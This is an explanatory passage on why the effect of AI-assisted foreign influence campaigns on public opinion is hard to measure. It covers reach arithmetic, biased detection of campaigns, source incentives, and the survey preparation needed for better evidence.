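Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects people had predicted and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. More than a year later, DiResta (2026) accepted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treated their effect on public opinion as an open question.

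Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. A campaign's effect on average opinion is

share of voters reached × effect on each voter reached

Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts, each seen by a different 350 voters, and each post moves its readers by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which would be a strong result in an experiment. The posts would reach about 0.2 percent of 150 million voters and move average opinion by about 0.01 points. A poll of 1,000 people measures the average only to within about 1.5 points, so it couldn't show whether the messages worked as well as in the laboratory or not at all. Isolating the effect of matching would be harder still.

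The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose investigators catch 90 percent of 80 clumsy campaigns but only 20 percent of 20 skillful ones. They would find 72 clumsy campaigns and 4 skillful ones, and could easily conclude that skillful campaigns are very rare. Real detection rates are unknown, but they are below 100 percent. Months after Meta and OpenAI exposed STOIC, DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) identified more than fifty undetected accounts that appeared to be connected to its network.

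Detection also lowers the reach that investigators record. Meta says it removed several of these networks before they could build an audience, so their small followings may reflect quick removal more than a failure to persuade. But a public campaign that reaches tens of millions of people is hard to hide, so the campaigns that investigators miss are more likely to be small, careful or private than enormous. Private conversations with chatbots are the largest gap in the evidence, because other users cannot see or report them.

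The sources have an interest in how effective these operations appear. AI companies and platforms look better if the operations they failed to prevent had little effect, while operators want their employers to think the effect was large. One user behind Storm-2035 asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved how effective Iran was. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to damage their trust in elections.

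Researchers can get better measurements, but only if they prepare before a campaign begins. Eady and colleagues could test the 2016 campaign only because they had surveyed the same people before and after it, had copies of their feeds, and later obtained Twitter's list of the fake accounts. To test matching as well, they would have needed to know which group each account claimed to belong to and how strongly each participant identified with that group.
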